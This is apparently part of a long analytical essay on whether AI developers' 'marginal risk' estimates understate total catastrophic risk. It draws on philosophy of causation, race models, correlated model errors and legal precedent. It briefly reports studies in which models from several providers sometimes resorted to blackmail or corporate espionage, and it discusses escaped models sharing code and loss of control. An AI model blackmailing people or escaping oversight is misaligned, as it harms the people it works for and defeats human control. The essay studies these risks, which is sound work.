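The threshold case is the most misleading, because both sums are zero even though the risk is 10 points. Simultaneous causes, preemption and a common cause have identical figures because v measures only how much risk there is, not how the harm comes about. They still need different remedies. Repairing the shared flaw would remove the whole risk in the common-cause case, but the other two cases have no such flaw to repair.

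David Lewis's "Causation" (1973) distinguishes Jane from Julie in the preemption case by tracing causes through chains of dependence. Bob's death depended on the poison in his cup at noon, because Julie had put her bottle away by then, and the poison in the cup depended on Jane. No such chain leads back to Julie. When two full doses act together, there is no chain from either, and Lewis left such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Jonathan Schaffer's "Overdetermining Causes" (2003) argues that each dose is a cause in its own right, not just the two together. If he is right, a developer whose but-for marginal is zero can still be a cause of a catastrophe.

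In Dyrkolbotn's most awkward case, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Theories of causation disagree about whether Jane is a cause of his death. It seems harsh to count her if she gave 1 per cent of a dose and absurd to excuse her if she gave 99 per cent, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. The but-for marginals don't help, because Julie's is the whole risk and Jane's is zero. They sum to the right total but leave out someone who poisoned Bob.

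### Misuse of interchangeable models

Misuse mostly involves preemption. A terrorist who gets everything they need from one chatbot has no reason to consult another, so the unused models are backups. Williams and colleagues argue that, when two models are equally capable, a company can weaken its safeguards to its rival's level without raising the total risk only if attackers know about the rival's risky model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

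Williams and colleagues rate the first as questionable. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and an attacker might simply use the most famous chatbot, even if an obscure one would help more. If the famous chatbot's developer then drops its safeguards, the attacker succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases, but not always. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard because the user has to supply the computing power.

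These two conditions determine the size of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of attackers first use one model and half use another that is equally dangerous, and that risk is proportional to the number of attackers who get help. If 70 per cent of them know about the other model, and 70 per cent of those could switch to it, then 49 per cent would carry on if they lost their first model. Removing either model would therefore prevent 51 per cent of the risk that passes through it. That is each company's but-for marginal, so the two marginals add up to 51 per cent of the total risk. In general, the sum falls short of the total by the share of attackers who would switch.

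Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives reasons to expect the share to vary. Running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which favours well-resourced attackers. But one professional team can remove the safeguards and release the modified model, which ordinary users then need only download. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Z.AI has an interest in this view because it releases open models itself, though Tse and colleagues also concede that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

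There is much better evidence on whether a substitute exists. A downloadable model is close to the extreme case of a rival with weak safeguards, so it matters how far such models lag behind the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's general index of capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

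Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Even so, models that anyone can download are already dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users.

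When the backup arrives after a lag, the marginal risk depends on the period measured. Suppose a company removes the safeguards from a new cyber model, and an open model of equal ability appears six months later. If the monthly risk is steady, the company's but-for marginal risk over five years is six months' worth, or a tenth of the total. Over the first six months, it is the entire risk. A tenth may be too low, because those first months matter more than later ones. Britain's AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards.

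Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can enable more harm together than any one of them alone. If attackers gain by combining models, the sum of the marginal risks can exceed the total risk. Failures of the other two conditions, where attackers don't know about a rival model or can't switch to it, bring the sum closer to the total.

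### Accidents and the number of users

Accidents such as bad medical advice, or a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, happen to particular users of particular models. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that weakens its safeguards exposes more people to this sort of harm, whatever its rivals have already done. Suppose three companies have 100 million users each, and weak safeguards at each company cause ten deaths a year that strong ones would prevent. If all three have weak safeguards, there are 30 deaths a year, and each company could prevent ten by restoring its own safeguards. These three reductions add up to the total because none of the deaths is overdetermined.

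If we ask about a company's absence instead of its safeguards, the answer again depends on where its users would go. If half of them moved to the other two companies and half stopped using chatbots, each company's marginal risk would be five deaths and the total would be 15.

### Loss of control and shared errors

Loss of control could have almost any of the five structures. Williams and colleagues imagine several escaped models exchanging code and strategies, which would make them complements. If the developers' chances of an escape are small and independent, the marginal risks nearly add up to the total. The sum is most misleading when the risk has a common cause, because every company could then report zero marginal risk while the total risk was large.

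A shared flaw can have most of this effect even if it isn't certain to cause a catastrophe at every company. Suppose five developers each have a stand-alone risk of 5 per cent. If the risks are independent, the total is 22.6 per cent and the but-for marginals sum to 20.4 points, or 90 per cent of the total. Now suppose the 5 per cent comes from a 10 per cent chance that all five models share a flaw and, if they do, a separate 50 per cent chance for each model of causing a catastrophe. The total falls to 9.7 per cent, but the marginals sum to only 1.6 points, or 16 per cent of the total.

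Rival developers' models can acquire the same flaw in many ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, lists poisoned data that compromises every developer's training, jailbreaks that work on all models, and weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to other software. Models with no obvious component in common may also fail in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed systems seem to process information similarly.

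Researchers have mostly studied this overlap with exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

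Forecasting seems to show even stronger agreement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions about real events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, so some correlation is inevitable. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception about the world.

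How often all the models fail together tells us more about the gap between the marginal estimates and the total risk. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items that tested whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were themselves divided on many items, so some of these answers may not be real errors. Kohli allowed for how divided the annotators were, and it explained little of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

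Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

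The same is true of catastrophic risk. In one arrangement of four equally likely futures, only A would cause a catastrophe in the first, only B in the second, and only C in the third, while any one of them would be enough to cause it in the fourth. In another arrangement, none of them would cause a catastrophe in the first future, but either A or B would be enough in the second, either A or C in the third, and either B or C in the fourth. In both arrangements, each developer has a stand-alone risk of 50 per cent and each pair has a risk of 75 per cent. But the total risk is 100 per cent in the first arrangement and 75 per cent in the second, and each developer's but-for marginal is 25 points in the first and zero in the second. A regulator who knew the risk from every developer and every pair therefore still could not work out the total.

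Real models share some failures but not all of them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs to the same specification for a missile-defence system, and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many joint failures were traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the common cause lay partly in the task. But the programs differed enough that grouping them in threes and taking the majority answer reduced average failures from 387 to 131.

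None of this concerns models escaping control, for which the closest evidence is *Agentic Misalignment*. In that study, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in fictional offices with access to email and sensitive information. According to text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when it served their goals. Anthropic took this as a sign of a fundamental risk rather than one company's quirk. The result makes a common cause more plausible, but it doesn't show that the models would fail in the same futures. Two companies' models could have the same bad tendency for the same reason yet trigger disasters independently.

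There is little research on whether individually safe AI systems are safe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on this theme, which includes correlated failures.

### Racing and developers that lower the total

Companies can also change how dangerous their rivals are. Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, models this as a contest in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Each player decides how few restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful and the player more likely to win, but the chance of a catastrophe, which is equally bad for everyone, depends only on the least careful player. Anyone more careful than the least careful player gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer.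 So in equilibrium everyone is equally reckless, at a level set by whichever player cares most about winning. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that using rivals as a baseline lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry.

In Polborn's worked example, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

Here π is what winning is worth to the most reckless player, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives 6.7 per cent for two players, 6.1 for three and 4.5 for five. A single developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk.

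On these figures, but-for marginals do not sum to the total risk. With two developers, removing either ends the race, so each has a marginal of 6.7 points, and the two sum to twice the total. With three, removing one raises the risk from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent, so each has a marginal of about −0.6 points, and the three sum to −1.8. Each of the three companies could truthfully report that it makes the world safer, although together they have created a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe where there was none. The risk is lower with three developers than with two because a small gain in power is less likely to decide who wins a more crowded contest, so developers gain less from recklessness.

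The total risk depends more on how much the third company values winning than on whether it exists. If it values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the risk with all three companies is 22.2 per cent, and the third company's marginal risk is 15.6 percentage points. The two moderate companies still have slightly negative marginals, of about −0.9 points each.

I would not put much weight on the claim that extra rivals help.

 

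Polborn's result depends on the risk of catastrophe being set only by the least careful developer, so that another equally careful developer adds no danger of its own. If each developer had a separate chance of causing a disaster, as in the base case of Jensen and colleagues, new entrants would add risk that could easily outweigh the benefit. Polborn's figures also describe the safest equilibrium, but maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too. In an earlier model, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether extra developers raise or lower the risk. The companies' own clauses about rivals suggest that they expect to react to one another, but the clauses don't show how much less careful any company became.

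A company's marginal can be negative even without a race. Suppose a careful company's chatbot causes one death per million users and a careless rival's causes five. Each has 10 million users, so there are 60 deaths in total. If the careful company closed and its users all moved to the rival, there would be 100, so its marginal is −40. By the same calculation, the careless company's marginal is +40, and the two again sum to zero.

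A second provider can also serve as a backup. Suppose a hospital network relies on one company's model, which has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous failure. If it can switch to another company's model with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing at the same time, the risk falls to 1 per cent, so each company's marginal risk is −9 points. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep such backups ready. But if both models share a flaw that always makes them fail together, the risk stays at 10 per cent.

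Models can also help defend against rivals' models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because attackers adapt within a week, faster than a hospital can. One incident can't show whether models prevent more harm than they add, and a company that claims its marginal risk is negative benefits if people believe they do.

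### Where the gap is likely to be large

The case for a large gap is strongest for misuse that needs only capabilities open models already have. Several substitutes exist, they are at most a few months behind the frontier by public measures, and nobody can withdraw them. The case is weakest on attackers' behaviour, because the evidence covers what models can do, not who knows about the substitutes or would switch to them. The gap should be much smaller for capabilities that only one or two closed models have, until other models catch up.

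For accidents, the gap between the total risk and the sum of the marginal estimates is probably small when a company is deciding about its own safeguards. For loss of control, the gap could be almost the whole risk, but that depends on inferring from test questions and simulated office scenarios to catastrophes that have not happened. The gap is least certain for racing, because the sum could be too high, too low or negative, and the evidence here is a few mathematical models with conflicting results.

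## The argument that a small difference excuses a developer

A marginal estimate can be accurate and still settle nothing about what a developer ought to do. To get from the estimate to a decision, the developer needs a moral argument, and the usual one has three steps:

1. What matters morally about an act is the difference it makes to total risk.
2. Given what its rivals are doing, this developer makes only a small difference.
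3. So its conduct is acceptable, even if the total risk is not.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the difference is merely small. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a developer that makes it a tenth of a percentage point more likely adds 100,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called this kind of mistake a size illusion in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), give the example of a donor who correctly thinks that one gift will make no significant difference to a famine, and wrongly infers that it will make no significant difference to anyone.

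The argument is stronger if the developer makes no difference to total risk, and stronger still if its work lowers that risk, because stopping would then make the world more dangerous.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic relies on the negative version of the argument. In its current policy, it describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would then "set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change of policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

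Holden Karnofsky, who led the new policy's development according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, gives the fullest defence. Speaking for himself, not Anthropic, he argues that if the company paused today, some developers not far behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity. They would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look deluded. He also thinks the leader in a race can most credibly propose that everyone stop, so a company that falls behind loses influence over whether that happens.

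Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince outsiders that they are dangerous. Anthropic was in this position when it applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. More than nine months later, after extensive research, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a company that paused during such a period as raising a false alarm.

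Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had passed one of the higher danger thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, so they were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure.

He still says that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He objects to promising a pause in advance. But Anthropic had already made commitments, and Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a whole post about whether it broke them. A promise can be a reason to act even when keeping it makes no difference to total risk, so the three-step argument doesn't answer the complaint that Anthropic broke its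 promises.

Karnofsky's defence is much better than the three-step argument, but it depends on more factual claims. It requires that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would take its place, that its safety research is valuable, and that it needs frontier models to do that research. Staff at every developer can believe such things about their own company, but they cannot all be right, because two rivals cannot each be more careful than the other.

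### Beans, water and two gunmen

Judging acts by the difference they make is a better guide to what to do than crediting each person with a share of a joint result, even if it can sound cold. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, considers a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform together. Suppose a woman could be one of the four, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself while a spare volunteer takes her place. If she counts her share of the joint rescue, she should stay, because her share is 25 lives and leaving saves only ten. But 110 people live if she leaves and 100 if she stays, so she should leave.

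Glover also thought that what matters is the difference an act makes, but he wanted people to count tiny differences. In his best-known case, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. They return a week later with some moral qualms, but lose them when they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

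Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero, and called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit ate 100 of the 10,000 beans, so each did one lunch's worth of harm, as in the first raid. By the same principle, a developer that slightly raises a terrorist's chance of success is responsible for that increase, even if nobody could detect it.

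Parfit agreed that such effects count, partly because he thought that pain could get worse by an amount too small to notice. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts his conclusion but finds all three of his main arguments for it, including this one, highly questionable. The dispute matters less for AI than for torture or hunger, because a rise in the probability of a catastrophe from 10 to 10.1 per cent is real even if nobody feels it.

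The bandit example does not apply to a developer whose but-for marginal is truly zero, because every bean a bandit takes leaves one fewer on the plate. Glover contrasted cases like the bandits' with elections, in which a candidate who already has enough votes gains nothing from another. He thought an act that makes no difference at all isn't wrong, but warned that people often overlook side effects. For instance, a vote for a party that is sure to lose may stop its support from spiralling downwards.

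Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes the same distinction with an example about water. Many people could each pour a pint into a cart that will carry water to thirsty, wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only one more drop, but Parfit thinks everyone should still pour. If the cart is already full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow, so there is no reason to add it. Similarly, once either of the interchangeable developers A and B is operating, the other makes no further difference, like someone adding a pint to a full cart.

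In 1984 Parfit had argued that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, because he would have died anyway, but together they harm him. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. A and B make up that group in their case, so on this view neither has an excuse.

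Parfit's principle is hard to apply when any two of three developers are enough to cause a catastrophe. Any two of them could prevent it by stopping, so all three pairs qualify as the smallest group, and the principle doesn't determine which pair did the harm. Björn Petersson raises a more general problem. If taking part can make an act wrong even when the act contributes nothing at the margin, something other than marginal contribution must determine who took part, and it isn't obvious what.

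By 1988 Parfit had abandoned the principle and written that the mistake had been his. He now held that the two gunmen together acted wrongly but that neither did so individually, if we judge only by what actually happened. He drew on Frank Jackson's paper "Group Morality", which points out that a group can have an alternative that no member has alone. Together the gunmen could have let the man live, but neither could have done so by himself.

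That does not clear the gunmen of blame, which Parfit thinks depends on what they had reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other expects to kill and is as guilty as any murderer. If the two agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because neither would have shot without the other's agreement, so either could have saved the man by refusing. The excuse is strongest if they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, but even then their motives may deserve blame.

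The second case should trouble AI developers. If a company joined the race when it was still unclear whether its rivals would carry on without it, and its arrival made them hurry, its decision to join made a difference. Even if those rivals would carry on without it now, the company cannot excuse that decision by citing the race that followed.

### Flat valleys and lower peaks

Parfit also distinguishes three situations in which people together produce a worse outcome than they could have. He pictures better outcomes as higher ground. Suppose there are two developers, the risk is 20 percentage points if both continue, and it is zero if both stop. What happens if only one stops determines where they are:

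| Situation | Both continue | One stops | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Flat valley | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Lower peak | 20 | 23 | 0 |

On a slope, either developer can lower the risk by 8 points by stopping alone, which is its but-for marginal. In a flat valley, each developer's but-for marginal is zero because stopping alone changes nothing, but the whole risk disappears if both stop. Parfit concludes that each should stop if there is even the slightest chance that the other will too, provided that stopping has no downside. On a lower peak, stopping alone makes things worse.

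A marginal risk of zero does not by itself justify continuing. It means only that the risk would stay the same if the developer stopped alone. Stopping is still the better choice if little would be lost by it, because others might follow. To justify continuing, the developer must show either that the losses from stopping would outweigh the chance that others would follow, or that stopping would increase the risk unless others stopped too. Anthropic makes the second argument when it says that careless developers would set the pace.

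Even in that case, stopping alone can lower the expected risk. Let q be the probability that one developer's stopping would persuade the other to stop, and assume that both will continue if the first does not stop. The expected risk after stopping is 23(1 − q), which is below 20 when q is more than 3/23, or about 13 per cent. If stopping alone raised the risk only to 21, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Karnofsky and his critics could disagree about q even if they agreed about all the ethics here.

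### Expected difference near a threshold

Developers rarely know how close an outcome is to its threshold. In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that this uncertainty gives people a reason to act even if they will probably change nothing. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases don't affect how many chickens farmers raise, but a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order and causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering.

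Kagan thought that imperceptible harms work the same way. If a victim reports no pain at a machine's first setting and agony at its thousandth, his report must change at some step in between. Kagan inferred that at least one step makes a perceptible difference, and that each torturer risks taking such a step.

Julia Nefsky replied later that year that the victim's report could change between two settings even if he felt no difference between them. She also objected that the chicken calculation balances only because of the particular numbers used. A threshold guarantees that somebody could trigger the harm, but not that any one person's chance of doing so is high enough to make the act wrong.

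Mark Budolfson developed this objection in a 2019 paper on what he calls the inefficacy objection to consequentialism. In one of his examples, Richard makes 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would make more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows these figures can be almost certain that one more purchase won't push sales past that threshold, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is far below the average effect. Budolfson thinks real supply chains, with their waste and spare stock, are often like this.

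For AI developers, either side could be right, depending on what the developers know. Suppose there are ten, and a catastrophe will follow if at least four have weak safeguards. One developer's safeguards then make the difference only if exactly three of its rivals are careless. If it thinks every number of careless rivals from zero to nine is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 10. Its expected contribution is a tenth of the harm, and ten developers with the same beliefs would together account for all of it. If it instead thinks each rival is independently 90 per cent likely to be careless, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. Strangely, the developer then has a better excuse because it expects its rivals to be more reckless.

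Nefsky argued in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it turns out to have made no difference, so long as the outcome might have failed to happen partly because too few people acted that way. A developer would then have a reason to keep strong safeguards as long as it remains open whether enough others will do so. Nefsky's account doesn't establish how strong this reason is, so a developer could accept the account and still decide that the commercial cost was too high.

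### What rivals do in response

The second step of the argument is to assume that a developer's choice won't affect what its rivals do. That assumption is reasonable for a commuter deciding whether to drive, since one more car won't change what most other commuters do. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that it is much less reasonable when there are few parties, such as nations or business corporations, because each one's choice may affect what enough of the others do.

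His example is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each had to decide on secret research without knowing what the other had chosen. But each could see which weapons the other produced and deployed, and these decisions recurred, so restraint by one might have led the other to show restraint later. AI companies can keep much of their training secret, but their releases are public. A developer therefore has more reason to expect a response when it weakens the safeguards on a public model than when it starts a secret training run. Several developers have also written rivals' conduct into their own policies, so they can hardly assume that nobody will respond to what they do.

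How rivals respond also depends on what they want. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In a *stag hunt*, each hunter would rather cooperate, but only if the other does too. Krueger suggests a very dangerous AI race is closer to a stag hunt, because few people would want to run an 80 per cent risk of extinction even if they were sure to win. Karnofsky also thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, but for the gloomier reason that some companies would welcome a rival's pause. Both could be right if those companies don't believe the risk is anywhere near 80 per cent. In that case, evidence of danger might do more to stop the race than an example of restraint.

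Even if rivals' conduct were fixed, a developer would have to know what it was. Developers can easily misjudge a competitor from outside, and the errors that Williams and colleagues expect would all make weaker safeguards seem justified. A company might overestimate a rival's model because the rival exaggerated its performance, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because they use a different but equally effective technique. Competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rigorously measure how well even their own safeguards work.

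### How safeguards erode

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and attackers always use the least protected one. The risk is 2 points if all three have strong safeguards and 10 if any has weak ones. One company weakens its safeguards, and the risk rises to 10. The second company correctly calculates that weakening its own would now add no risk, so it does the same. The third then follows.

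The risk is still 10, but it has become harder to reduce. At first, the company that started the decline could have brought the risk back to 2 by restoring its own safeguards, but now all three companies would have to restore theirs. Each can truthfully report that strong safeguards on its model alone would not lower the risk.

The second company's decision was therefore more harmful than its marginal estimate suggested. If there was a 30 per cent chance that the first company would change course, either by choice or because a regulator required it, the second gave up an expected reduction in risk of 2.4 points. A marginal estimate omits this loss if it treats rivals' conduct as fixed.

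Williams and colleagues call the sudden form of this decline a "race to the bottom", in which one defector weakens its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to would not necessarily prevent such a race. In the example, a follower could keep that promise by weakening its safeguards until they allowed 9 points of risk, compared with the rival's 10.

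The gradual form, called the "boiling frog", needs no defector because each company weakens its safeguards a little, and every decision looks reasonable in isolation. Glover's principle covers these decisions, since each company adds some risk. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, every company after the first defector reports zero marginal risk.

Companies do have reasons to resist. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that weakening a safeguard after publicly recognising the danger could increase a company's legal liability. They present both kinds of erosion as plausible scenarios, not observations.

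The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, has similar worries about gradual "risk creep". It also warns that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Among other remedies, it suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. That could slow risk creep, but it would do little about a company that has already lowered the baseline.

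### The comparison with unsafe laboratories

Krueger makes the moral case against marginal risk most bluntly in a blog post, *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic every month. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. He says this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

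Krueger is right about the laboratory, but a marginal risk calculation supports the same conclusion. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and two have a combined chance of 21.4 per cent if their accidents are independent. The second laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points, which is not a small difference. Two laboratories that each plan to publish instructions for making the same virus would be a closer parallel to interchangeable AI models. Either could truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve little. Most people would probably still condemn both, but the case is less obvious than Krueger's.

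Krueger concedes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he doubts that many people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's lives at risk. He also calls marginal reasoning anti-cooperative, because each developer asks how much risk it may add when they should all be coordinating to avoid building any AI that poses an unacceptable risk.

One commenter replied that Krueger had missed the point, because people who work on advanced AI justify it by the belief that they are improving the odds of a good future, not by their small marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing marginal risk as an institutional concept, not anyone's personal reasons. The commenter's description fits Karnofsky, whose case depends on Anthropic making the world safer. It fits OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses less well, since they let a company adjust its protections when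 the effect on risk is limited, whether or not the company is improving anything.

Glover anticipated the worry about institutions. If people believed it was all right to do terrible things whenever their own part made no difference, many would wrongly persuade themselves that their part made none. A philosopher who thinks the principle is true might therefore want to keep it secret, a position known as *esoteric morality*. AI companies can't keep it secret, because they publish their reasoning in policies that their rivals can read and copy.

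### When every developer is right

If each of the three companies with weak safeguards applies the argument without error or bias, each reports that restoring its safeguards alone would not reduce the risk, and each leaves them as they are. The total risk stays at 10 points, although the companies could together remove 8 of them. On Parfit's later view, the companies act wrongly together, but perhaps none of them acts wrongly individually. He also held that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each company is blameless, nobody is to blame for what they do together, even if it leads to a catastrophe they could have prevented.

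A natural objection is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this. Glover was unimpressed by such questions because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every developer followed the rule "build dangerous AI", the result would be terrible. But if they all followed the rule "build it only if the others won't stop", they might all continue or all stop without breaking it. On a lower peak, the first developer to resume after a general halt would raise the risk from zero to 23 points, so resuming would be wrong by the same reasoning that now excuses each developer for continuing.

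A developer that wants to use the argument honestly therefore has to consider more than its decision about its own model. It can also propose an agreement, share evidence of danger, or support rules that bind its rivals, and the argument excuses a failure to do these things only if they too would make no difference. According to Anthropic's policy, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety cases of all relevant frontier developers. A company that believes it can do little about the risk alone has an especially strong reason to work for such an arrangement, and to accept it even if the judges rule against its own models.

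## Legal causation when each cause alone was unnecessary

After a catastrophe, a developer could argue in court, as companies now do in their risk reports, that the harm would have happened without it. Railways, polluters and insurers made this argument to judges long before anyone made it about AI. Judges usually accept it because they usually apply the but-for test. But in some cases everyone who took part would be excused under this test, so lawyers have developed a broader test of causation for these cases.

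### Two fires

Courts prefer the but-for question partly because it matches ordinary speech. In the US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a baseball game in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, everyone who knows the game would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If it wins 5–2, a reader would be surprised to see the win attributed to that home run in the sports pages. The question also works for harms with several causes. If someone poisons a man already weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it, however much the diseases contributed.

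The question has a strange answer when either of two causes would have been enough. In October 1918, after a severe drought, a fire destroyed Jacob Anderson's property in north-eastern Minnesota. Anderson said a railway's locomotive had started it in a peat bog, but the railway blamed other fires of unknown origin that were burning nearby. A jury awarded him $2,162.83, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the award in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920). An earlier Wisconsin decision suggested that a company owes nothing if its fire merges with one that nobody is responsible for and that would have done the same damage. The Minnesota court refused to adopt that rule and held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the destruction.

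Wisconsin's supreme court returned to the problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). A locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned Kingston's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court made the railway pay for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other, and the victim would get nothing. It would have decided differently if the railway had shown that the other fire had a natural origin or was much larger. On that reasoning, an AI developer could not escape liability because an equally careless rival would have caused the same harm, but it might if a natural pandemic would have.

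### The NESS test

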